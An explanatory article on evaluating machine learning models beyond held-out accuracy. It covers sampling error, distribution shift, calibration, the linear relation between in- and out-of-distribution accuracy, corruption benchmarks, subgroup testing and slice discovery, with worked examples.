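# Testing whether machine learning models are reliable and robust, with and beyond metrics

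## What a standard test of a model shows and what it leaves out

Testing a machine learning model for reliability and robustness means gathering evidence about how it will behave in use, where the data, users and surroundings may differ from those in its developers' tests. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Some models are classifiers, which sort an input such as an X-ray into one of a few classes. Language models produce text, and agents plan and act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. Developers of all these systems usually report a score on a standard test. The score is strong evidence for one conclusion, but people routinely draw other conclusions from it too.

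### The held-out test and its assumption

During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the right answers, or labels, on a large set of examples. A big enough model can do this partly by memorising, so success on those examples is poor evidence that it will succeed on new ones. Developers therefore set aside some examples from the same source before training and use them only for testing. The share of this held-out test set that the model gets right is its accuracy. The practice became a norm after the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, had seen many ambitious promises about artificial intelligence fail and turned to concrete tasks with public training data and unseen test data (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025).

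The logic resembles that of an opinion poll. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its label, and ℓ for a function that returns 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The test yields the empirical error, an average over n items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over everything the source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the test error stand in for the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The items must be independent draws from one fixed distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions can suffice, but the estimate is then usually less certain.

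What a standard test shows depends mostly on the i.i.d. condition. When it holds, every correlation from training reappears in the test with the same character, as Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). So a model that has learned what pneumonia looks like may score no better than one that has learned something else that accompanies pneumonia in that source of data. This does no harm if all future patients come from the same source. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) accordingly treat a held-out test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution, which doesn't cover data from anywhere else.

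Test data is independent of the model less often than one might expect. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at the competition site Kaggle, describe a contest on detecting signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files class by class without resetting the timestamps, so entrants could predict the answer from a file's metadata. The problem is worse with language models because they train on enormous collections of text. Every major one that Sculley and colleagues tried had learned detailed information about standard Kaggle test sets. If outsiders cannot audit the training data, it is hard to tell whether a strong score comes from recall. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) makes this point about forecasting models.

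### How precise a score is

Suppose the conditions hold. A different random draw of test items would still have given a slightly different score, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to express that. For a score s on n right-or-wrong items, the standard error is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A model that gets 95% of 1,000 items right has a standard error of 0.69 points, so its interval is about plus or minus 1.4 points, from 93.6% to 96.4%. Halving that width takes four times as many items.

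The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both have sampling error. If one model gets 95% and another 94% on separate samples of 1,000 items, the interval on the difference is plus or minus 2 points, twice the gap. Running both models on the same items and comparing them question by question narrows the interval, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Published rankings often don't account for this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses one public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

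The formula also treats every question as an independent draw. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions but only 588 groups of related questions, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions about it. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP was about three times the naive one, which ignores this grouping.

Even a correct interval accounts only for chance in which test items were drawn. It doesn't account for wrong labels. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of wrong labels at 6% for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. Adding more items with the same fault only narrows the interval around a wrong score, and leaked items have the same effect. The interval also describes only one trained model, although the same training procedure can produce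 many models that score alike and behave differently elsewhere (underspecification). Nor does the interval show whether the score is evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure (construct validity).

### When the data change

The largest thing a standard test leaves out is data from a different source. Data from the training source are called in-distribution (ID), and data from other sources are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Three quantities help classify these shifts: p(x), how often each kind of input occurs; p(y), how common each label is; and p(y|x), how likely a label is given the input.

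In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. A cartoon cat still has the label "cat", but it looks very different from the training photographs.

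Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, a disease may become rarer after the winter while sick lungs look the same as before. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and clears 95% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, its accuracy is 94.5% and two thirds of its alarms are right. If only 1% are sick, its accuracy rises slightly to about 95%, but fewer than one in six of its alarms are right, so a doctor who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

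Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so the correct prediction for the same input changes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives a hospital example. Where staff intervene early, fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state, so a model trained at a hospital where staff intervene later will overestimate their risk.

The mix of subgroups in the data can change while the distribution within each subgroup stays the same. A subgroup is a part of the data that shares some feature, such as one hospital or one age band. A clinic that starts to take more elderly patients goes through this kind of shift. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), if group i makes up a share αᵢ of the old data and βᵢ of the new, the overall distribution moves from Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) to Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y), where pᵢ(x, y) is the distribution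 within group i.

Some of these shifts are easier to notice than others. Covariate shift can be detected from the inputs alone, and Dive into Deep Learning describes a way to correct for it without new labels. A second classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and the training examples that most resemble the new inputs are then given more weight. This correction fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in training. Concept shift may not change the inputs at all. In the chapter's extreme example, every cat becomes a dog overnight while the pictures stay the same, so only new labels could reveal the shift.

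### One classifier, two hospitals

Imagine a classifier that marks chest X-rays as pneumonia or clear. It is right on 95% of images from group A and on 60% from group B, where the groups might be two makes of scanner or two age bands. At the hospital that tests it, 90% of images come from group A:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%

A second hospital, with equal numbers from each group, buys the same classifier:

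0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 60% = 77.5%

Nothing in the model has changed. Each ten percentage points of the mix that move from A to B cost 3.5 points of accuracy.

If the first hospital had used 1,000 images, the interval around its score would have been plus or minus 1.7 points. The second hospital's score differs from the first's by eight times that margin. Scoring group B separately would not have told the first hospital much, because it had only 100 images from that group, and the interval around their 60% score is nearly plus or minus 10 points. It would need about 5,050 images from group B to measure that score as precisely as the earlier 95% score on 1,000 items.

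The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls it "hidden stratification" and reports performance gaps of more than 20% between subsets, with larger groups dominating the overall score. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* reports that chest X-ray classifiers have missed disease more often in underserved patients, and more often still in patients who belong to several underserved groups.

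### Right answers for reasons that do not travel

Group B may fare badly because the model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other settings. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink predicted cancer, including in held-out images from the same clinics. The doctors may also have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case a model would have to use the ink to reach the best possible held-out accuracy. But the model is supposed to help make the diagnosis, so in deployment the ink would not be there yet.

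The way people collect data can introduce a pattern that inflates a model's test score. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but its healthy samples came from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, and its held-out score would have been very high. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* names cues from the hospital or the X-ray machine as a possible source of inflated internal scores for pneumonia models.

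### Reliability, robustness and calibration

Accuracy is only one of the properties that matter once people depend on a model. Another is reliability, which is how dependably a system does its intended job over repeated use under stated conditions. A single pass through a test set cannot establish reliability. A language model that always fails the same 5% of questions can get the same score as one that has a 5% chance of failing each question, although the two are very different to work with.

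Robustness, one part of reliability, is how well a model's performance holds when inputs or conditions change in a specified way. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes made by an attacker from those caused by sensor noise, weather or the passing of time. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word more broadly in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), to include performance in uses that nobody foresaw. This broader robustness is desirable but hard to test, because without a specified change a tester has nothing definite to check.

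Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 predictions that a well-calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues put it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin Bₘ between accuracy and average confidence, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

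ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained, and the model solved nine of them. That is remarkable for a machine, but far below the 54 or so that its probabilities implied.

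| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Multiplying each gap by its number of problems, adding the results and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The probabilities could still have helped a mathematician decide what to try first, because a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 0.5 or above, so its lower estimates were not tested.

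ECE can miss errors in confidence that cancel out across groups. Suppose the X-ray classifier assigns a confidence of 0.915 to every image. At the first hospital its ECE is exactly zero, although its confidence is far too high for group B and too low for group A. Calibration depends on the mix of data, as accuracy does, so at the second hospital the ECE is 0.14.

Accuracy also doesn't show how well calibrated a model is. The most accurate of the 15 language models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated. Corso and colleagues measured more than 500 models on accuracy, calibration, two kinds of robustness and the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs, and found these properties largely independent of one another.

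### Counting and reading

The assessments so far have been quantitative, meaning that someone fixes a rule in advance and computes a number from it. Qualitative assessment means judging a model by reading its outputs, watching it in use or questioning its users, rather than only computing a score. The two differ mainly in when the categories are chosen, because a person reading outputs can find new ones along the way. A radiologist who reads through the 85 images that the classifier got wrong at the first hospital might notice that many come from one portable scanner, a category that no test had included. She would probably then count them, and would find that 40 of the 85 errors came from this scanner, which supplied a tenth of all the images.

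Most qualitative work ends in some counting of this kind, and quantitative work starts from judgement, since somebody has to choose what to count and what number is good enough. NIST assigns the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement for that reason among others. Researchers and engineers disagree about where to put the effort, and their positions fall into six broad views:

- Held-out accuracy is a good guide, and a model that does better on the standard test will usually do better elsewhere.
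- An average hides too much, so testers should score models separately on subgroups and on shifted data.
- Testers should write down the behaviour they expect and check it case by case with stress tests, each built to probe one required behaviour.
- Reliability is an engineering quantity, which testers should measure through repeated trials and failure rates under stated conditions.
- A score counts as evidence only once somebody has argued, with support, for what it measures.
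- Evaluators have to read what models produce and observe them at work, because no metric picks up a failure that nobody thought to define.

People can hold several of these views at once, but the views differ on four questions. Does robustness come with higher average accuracy, or do developers have to pursue it separately? Do test results carry over to actual use, where people adapt to the model and conditions keep changing? How far can anyone trust the judgements of the human or automated readers that qualitative work depends on? And how far can any amount of testing rule out rare but serious failures?

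## The view that accuracy on held-out data is a good guide

People who trust held-out accuracy usually accept that it falls when the data change, but they expect the ranking of the models to stay the same. The standard test also has practical advantages. Once the data are labelled, scoring another model takes little extra work. Every team computes the same metric on the same items, so outsiders can compare models from laboratories that have never worked together, and a developer whose method loses has little room to dispute the result.

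Model rankings seem to hold across datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it the same size as the image benchmark ImageNet but as different as possible in other ways. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies change even between similar datasets, which is why the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. But because each design was trained again on the new data, ImageNot doesn't show how an already trained model will do on images from somewhere else, which is what a hospital buying a finished classifier needs to know.

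### A test set built twice

By 2019 researchers had competed for almost a decade on the same test images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. One worry was that their models had become fitted to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the procedures used to build the original test sets. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, the original source, that were uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

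Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order, however, barely changed. That model slipped from first place to third, and AlexNet, a much older network, was 64th on both lists. A straight line summarises the ImageNet results well, with accuracies in per cent:

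new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Chance in the choice of images can't explain a fall of this size, because the interval around each new score was only about plus or minus one point. Nor does the pattern look like overfitting to the old test. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, the latest models should have gained least on the new ones, but each extra point on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. (Test reuse could still have cost every model the same amount, which Recht and colleagues concede they cannot rule out.)

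The researchers' preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder, and they tried other ways of picking images from the same pool. In the main version, workers had selected the images about as often as they selected the original ones, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. With only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it fell by 3.2 points. With the most often selected images in each class, it rose by 2.1 points. The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions by hand. A detail of data cleaning therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, but in each version the models fell along a straight line when their new accuracy was plotted against their original accuracy. This is good evidence for trusting how the test ranks models, but the 14-point change is a strong reason to distrust the accuracy scores themselves.

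### Accuracy on the line

Two larger projects looked for the same pattern elsewhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most conditions were synthetic, meaning the test images were edited, but seven were natural shifts with unedited images, such as video frames. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and added satellite and wildlife images. On most of the natural shifts, ID and OOD accuracy rose together along a nearly straight line.

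The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
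| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst-scoring region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras at new sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 63 | 0.536 |

The fit is looser for the wildlife cameras, and on tissue slides from a new hospital there was no clear line at all.

To draw such a line, a researcher scores every model on both test sets and plots it as a point. Raw percentages give a less exact line, partly because accuracy can't go above 100%. The researcher therefore converts each accuracy with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ runs the calculation backwards. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the step from 89% to 99% is more than four times as long as the step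 from 50% to 60%. Fitting a straight line to the converted points gives a slope u and an intercept v:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v

Suppose that u is 0.9 and v is −0.5, and that a new model gets 80% on the ID test. The probit of 0.80 is 0.84, so the line gives 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.26. Converting back, Φ(0.26) is 0.60, and the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 60%. If the model actually gets 66%, it is six points better than its ID accuracy would suggest. Taori and colleagues call this difference effective robustness:

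effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted by the line

A rival model with 90% ID accuracy and 74% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of zero, since the line predicts 74%. It would still be the better model to use on the new data. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method does anything that higher accuracy alone would not, but a buyer shouldn't rank products by it. For example, models given adversarial training, in which they learn from inputs altered to fool them, averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames. Yet for one common network design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average.

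Why would there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present only as an illustration. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², average accuracy on the test set works out as

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Taking the probit of both sides gives a converted accuracy of (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but each classifier keeps the same skill, so plotting the classifiers' converted accuracies on the second set against those on the first must give a straight line. A harder second set lowers the line, and one whose images vary more in difficulty flattens it. This assumes that a single number describes how good a classifier is on both test sets. If one classifier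 were better on daylight photographs and another on night-time ones, a change in the mix of photographs could reverse their ranking.

Miller and colleagues find a related condition in a simplified mathematical setting, where they prove that the line appears when the direction of the shift is random and unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift, the line can disappear. The view is therefore more likely to hold for a new batch of ordinary photographs than for inputs chosen by an opponent looking for weaknesses.

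### Why plain training is hard to beat

Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises only the average error on the training data and makes no special provision for shifted data. Researchers have proposed many methods that do, for instance by giving more weight to the worst-scoring group or by discouraging the model from using features that vary between sources. The results have been disappointing. Taori and colleagues studied 86 models with robustness interventions, and most of the interventions brought little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. They also cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which plain training did at least as well as eight algorithms designed to generalise to new sources.

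Part of the explanation is that some apparent gains in robustness were gains in accuracy. A new method often comes with a better network or more careful tuning, which raises ID and OOD accuracy together, so a fair comparison gives plain training the same improvements. A method meant to ignore unreliable features also has to identify them from the training data, which may not show which features will fail later. Success on edited images is also a poor guide to success on newly collected ones. Among models in the collection other than standard ImageNet models, effective robustness to corruptions such as blur and simulated fog had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

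Changing the training data has improved effective robustness more than changing the algorithm. Miller and colleagues found that changing the network's settings, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line but not off it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise treats the size of the training set as irrelevant to effective robustness if the distribution stays the same. CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, sits well above the line for ordinary ImageNet models. Extra data doesn't always help, however. In the 2020 collection, the best case on the rebuilt ImageNet test reduced the accuracy drop only from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data gained no effective robustness.

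Real settings often change in several ways at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data, using more than 100,000 models. They made most of the pairs by resampling images with several labelled attributes. In a collection of drawn shapes, for example, the task is to name the shape. If nearly all squares in the training data are red, colour is spuriously correlated with shape. The researchers could also make red shapes rare in training or leave out blue ones, and apply different changes to different attributes at the same time.

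Algorithms that helped under one kind of shift tended to help under the others, even if they were designed for only one. Simultaneous shifts usually did more damage than a single shift. The exception was spurious correlation, which was so hard by itself that adding other shifts made almost no difference. On these constructed datasets, an ordinary pre-trained network averaged 81.5%, while two specialised methods, GroupDRO and IRM, averaged 81.2% and 80.3%. Automatically varying the training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours, raised the average to 85.9%. Pre-training mattered most, since the ordinary network reached only 62.4% without it.

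Image variation also raised accuracy when there was no shift, as one would expect if the view were right. Still, Jeon and colleagues mainly compared algorithms on shifted data. Their results suggest that algorithms robust to one shift tend to be robust to another, which is a weaker finding than that the same algorithms would have ranked best by in-distribution accuracy.

People who hold this view conclude that developers should work on raising accuracy and broadening training data, and should choose between candidate models by their held-out scores. They also think that anyone who claims a separate improvement in robustness should show a model that is more accurate under distribution shift than its held-out accuracy predicts. Miller and colleagues endorse choosing models by held-out score only for shifts where the correlation holds, and they explicitly reject the idea that researchers should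 work on in-distribution accuracy alone.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

A language model that scores well in one subject tends to score well in others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68.

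Researchers can also measure how much of a table of benchmark scores a single number per model would reproduce. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would capture roughly a twelfth of the variation, or 8%. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) started with 421 model configurations from a public leaderboard. For the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first component captured 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, using a related method.

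The size of this general factor depends on which models and tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component explains about half of the variation in a broader but less complete dataset. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after models specialised in reasoning arrived. The later figure is based on only four models, so it is at most suggestive.

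Some of the agreement between benchmarks arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. A table that spans several years will therefore show a strong general factor even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough to include no change. A simple average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in scores on tests of professional and agent work, and three factors predicted 81%. The variation that the average doesn't predict may still be what matters to a buyer choosing between two current models.

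Uneven preparation may explain some of the remaining disagreements. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings differed when the models were tested without further preparation, but agreed much better once every model had been prepared for the task in the same way. This suggests that the models' underlying abilities vary less across tasks than their raw scores do. People who use a model without preparing it will still see the differences, though.

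A general factor in benchmark scores could have different causes. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on each skill that customers want. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both cases, but in the contingent case high scores would be a poor guide to performance on a task that no developer had worked on. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that is absent from their training data, and seeing whether the general factor still predicts the results. Outsiders would struggle to choose such a task without access to that data.

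### What would count against the view

It would be a serious problem for this view if the ranking of language models on an unusual task bore no relation to their general scores. It would also be a serious problem if a training method that used no extra data repeatedly made models more accurate on many natural shifts than their held-out accuracy predicts, because developers could then pursue robustness separately. A large drop in accuracy on new data would not refute the view, since its holders already expect one.

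One could also look directly for robustness as a quality separate from held-out accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) provides a way to do this for language models, by correlating their scores on two out-of-distribution test sets after removing the effect of in-distribution performance. If models had no robustness beyond what held-out accuracy measures, little correlation should remain.

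The strongest evidence against this view would be a realistic shift, or a large and recognisable part of one, on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. Choosing the top scorer would then mean choosing the wrong model for those cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such subsets inside several standard OOD benchmarks.

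## The view that models need tests on subgroups and shifted data

No one can tell that the top-scoring models do badly on a subset of the data until someone scores that subset separately. People who hold this view therefore list the changes they can foresee, such as a new scanner or an older group of patients, and test the model under each of them. A single robustness test would be less work, but passing it may not show that the model can handle other changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but made them consistently worse on satellite images. The results of Jeon and colleagues are evidence to the contrary, though mainly for constructed shifts.

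### Splitting the test set and shifting it

A stratified test splits an existing test set by some feature and scores each part separately. If Aᵢ is the value of the feature for item i, the part for value a is, in the notation of D'Amour and colleagues,

D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a}

This test would expose the X-ray classifier's weakness on group B. It needs no new images or diagnoses, but somebody must have recorded the feature, and each group must have enough items for a precise score.

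A shifted test uses data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in a specified way. The tester can transform the existing inputs and keep their labels, for example by adding noise to photographs, which isolates one change at little cost. Alternatively, the tester can collect new data with another instrument or in another place. This is closer to actual use, but several things usually change at once. (D'Amour and colleagues also compare single inputs with altered copies, which is the core of case-by-case testing.)

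### Corruption suites

The best-known set of transformed images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, including electronic noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, since the test is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

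Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, the older network. If E(f, c, s) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. Its best result was 57, on changes in brightness, and its worst was 89, on images blurred as if by frosted glass.

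ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so a lower mCE doesn't mean that it coped better with damage. A relative version subtracts each model's clean error first:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

By this measure the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet, and perhaps slightly less.

Researchers still use suites of this kind. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, uses the CIFAR versions to test calibration. Other researchers design corruptions for one field. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added clouds, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite and aerial images, again at five severities. Synthetic clouds only approximate real ones, but testers can make them as thick as they need.

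### Collected shifts and the worst group

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts rather than shifts made by editing images. The table gives results for five of them, all with standard training. Macro F1 is the average across species of a score that combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of the animals it finds.

| Task | Change | Measure | Comparison score | Score under the change |
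|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in camera photographs | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Naming land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Flagging toxic comments | Worst group instead of average | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Predicting stars from product reviews | Reviewer at the 10th percentile instead of average | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |

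The toxic-comment result is a worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups the tester defined. Each group here contains either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention a particular identity, such as Muslim or female. A classifier that has learned to associate an identity with toxicity will wrongly flag harmless comments that mention it, but these comments are too few to lower average accuracy much. A training method that prioritises the worst group raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the other nine datasets, specialised methods mostly failed to beat plain training.

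A model may score lower on new data only because the new data are harder. Wheat heads, for example, are difficult to pick out wherever the crop grows densely, so a detector trained on European images might do badly on North American fields for that reason alone. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained a second detector on a mixture that included images from the new regions, and tested both detectors on the same images. The second detector scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliarity with the new regions. This check needs labelled data from the new source, which a developer may not have.

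Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops, so the size of these drops is little evidence of how often shifts do harm. They left out several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one in which an object detector for driving moved between locations. That is a good reason to measure the effect of a foreseeable shift before paying to fix it.

### Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

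A test cannot be stratified by a feature that is missing from the records. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers for collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifiers often erred on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. X-ray archives may not record whether a drain is present. Slice discovery is the search for such subgroups, or slices, in data without labels for them.

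*CB-SLICE* (2026), by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, is a method for models that work in two stages. Such a model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Collect the validation images that the model got wrong.
2. Find the concepts that most influence those errors. Let ĉᵢ be the predicted probability of concept i and ŷ the predicted probabilities of the diagnoses. The algorithm forces the concept to "absent" and then to "present", giving new predictions ŷ₀ and ŷ₁, and computes Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ), where D measures how far apart two distributions are. It keeps the concepts with the highest average T in each class.
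3. Describe each error by its scores h on those concepts and fit a set of bell-shaped clusters to them. The probability that an error belongs to slice j is αⱼ N(h | μⱼ, Σⱼ) / Σₙ αₙ N(h | μₙ, Σₙ), where α is a cluster's weight, μ its centre and Σ its spread. The fitting also rewards slices whose members share both their true concepts and the concepts that the model predicted.
4. Change each concept in turn to see which changes most affect membership of the slice. Those concepts become its keywords.
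5. Rank the slices by how far their members share the same wrong diagnosis and resemble one another. To push very small slices down the list, multiply by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the slice's effective size. If the user sets τ to 20, a slice of five errors keeps 22% of its score and a slice of 100 keeps 99%.

Because the algorithm clusters only errors, a slice may be large just because that type of image is common. The tester must therefore gather all the images that fit the keywords, including those the model got right, and compute the model's accuracy on them. For ordinary classifiers, *AIA²* (2026) clusters inputs by both their content and the model's predictions, because predictions alone would group unrelated inputs and clusters based only on content would not reflect the model's behaviour.

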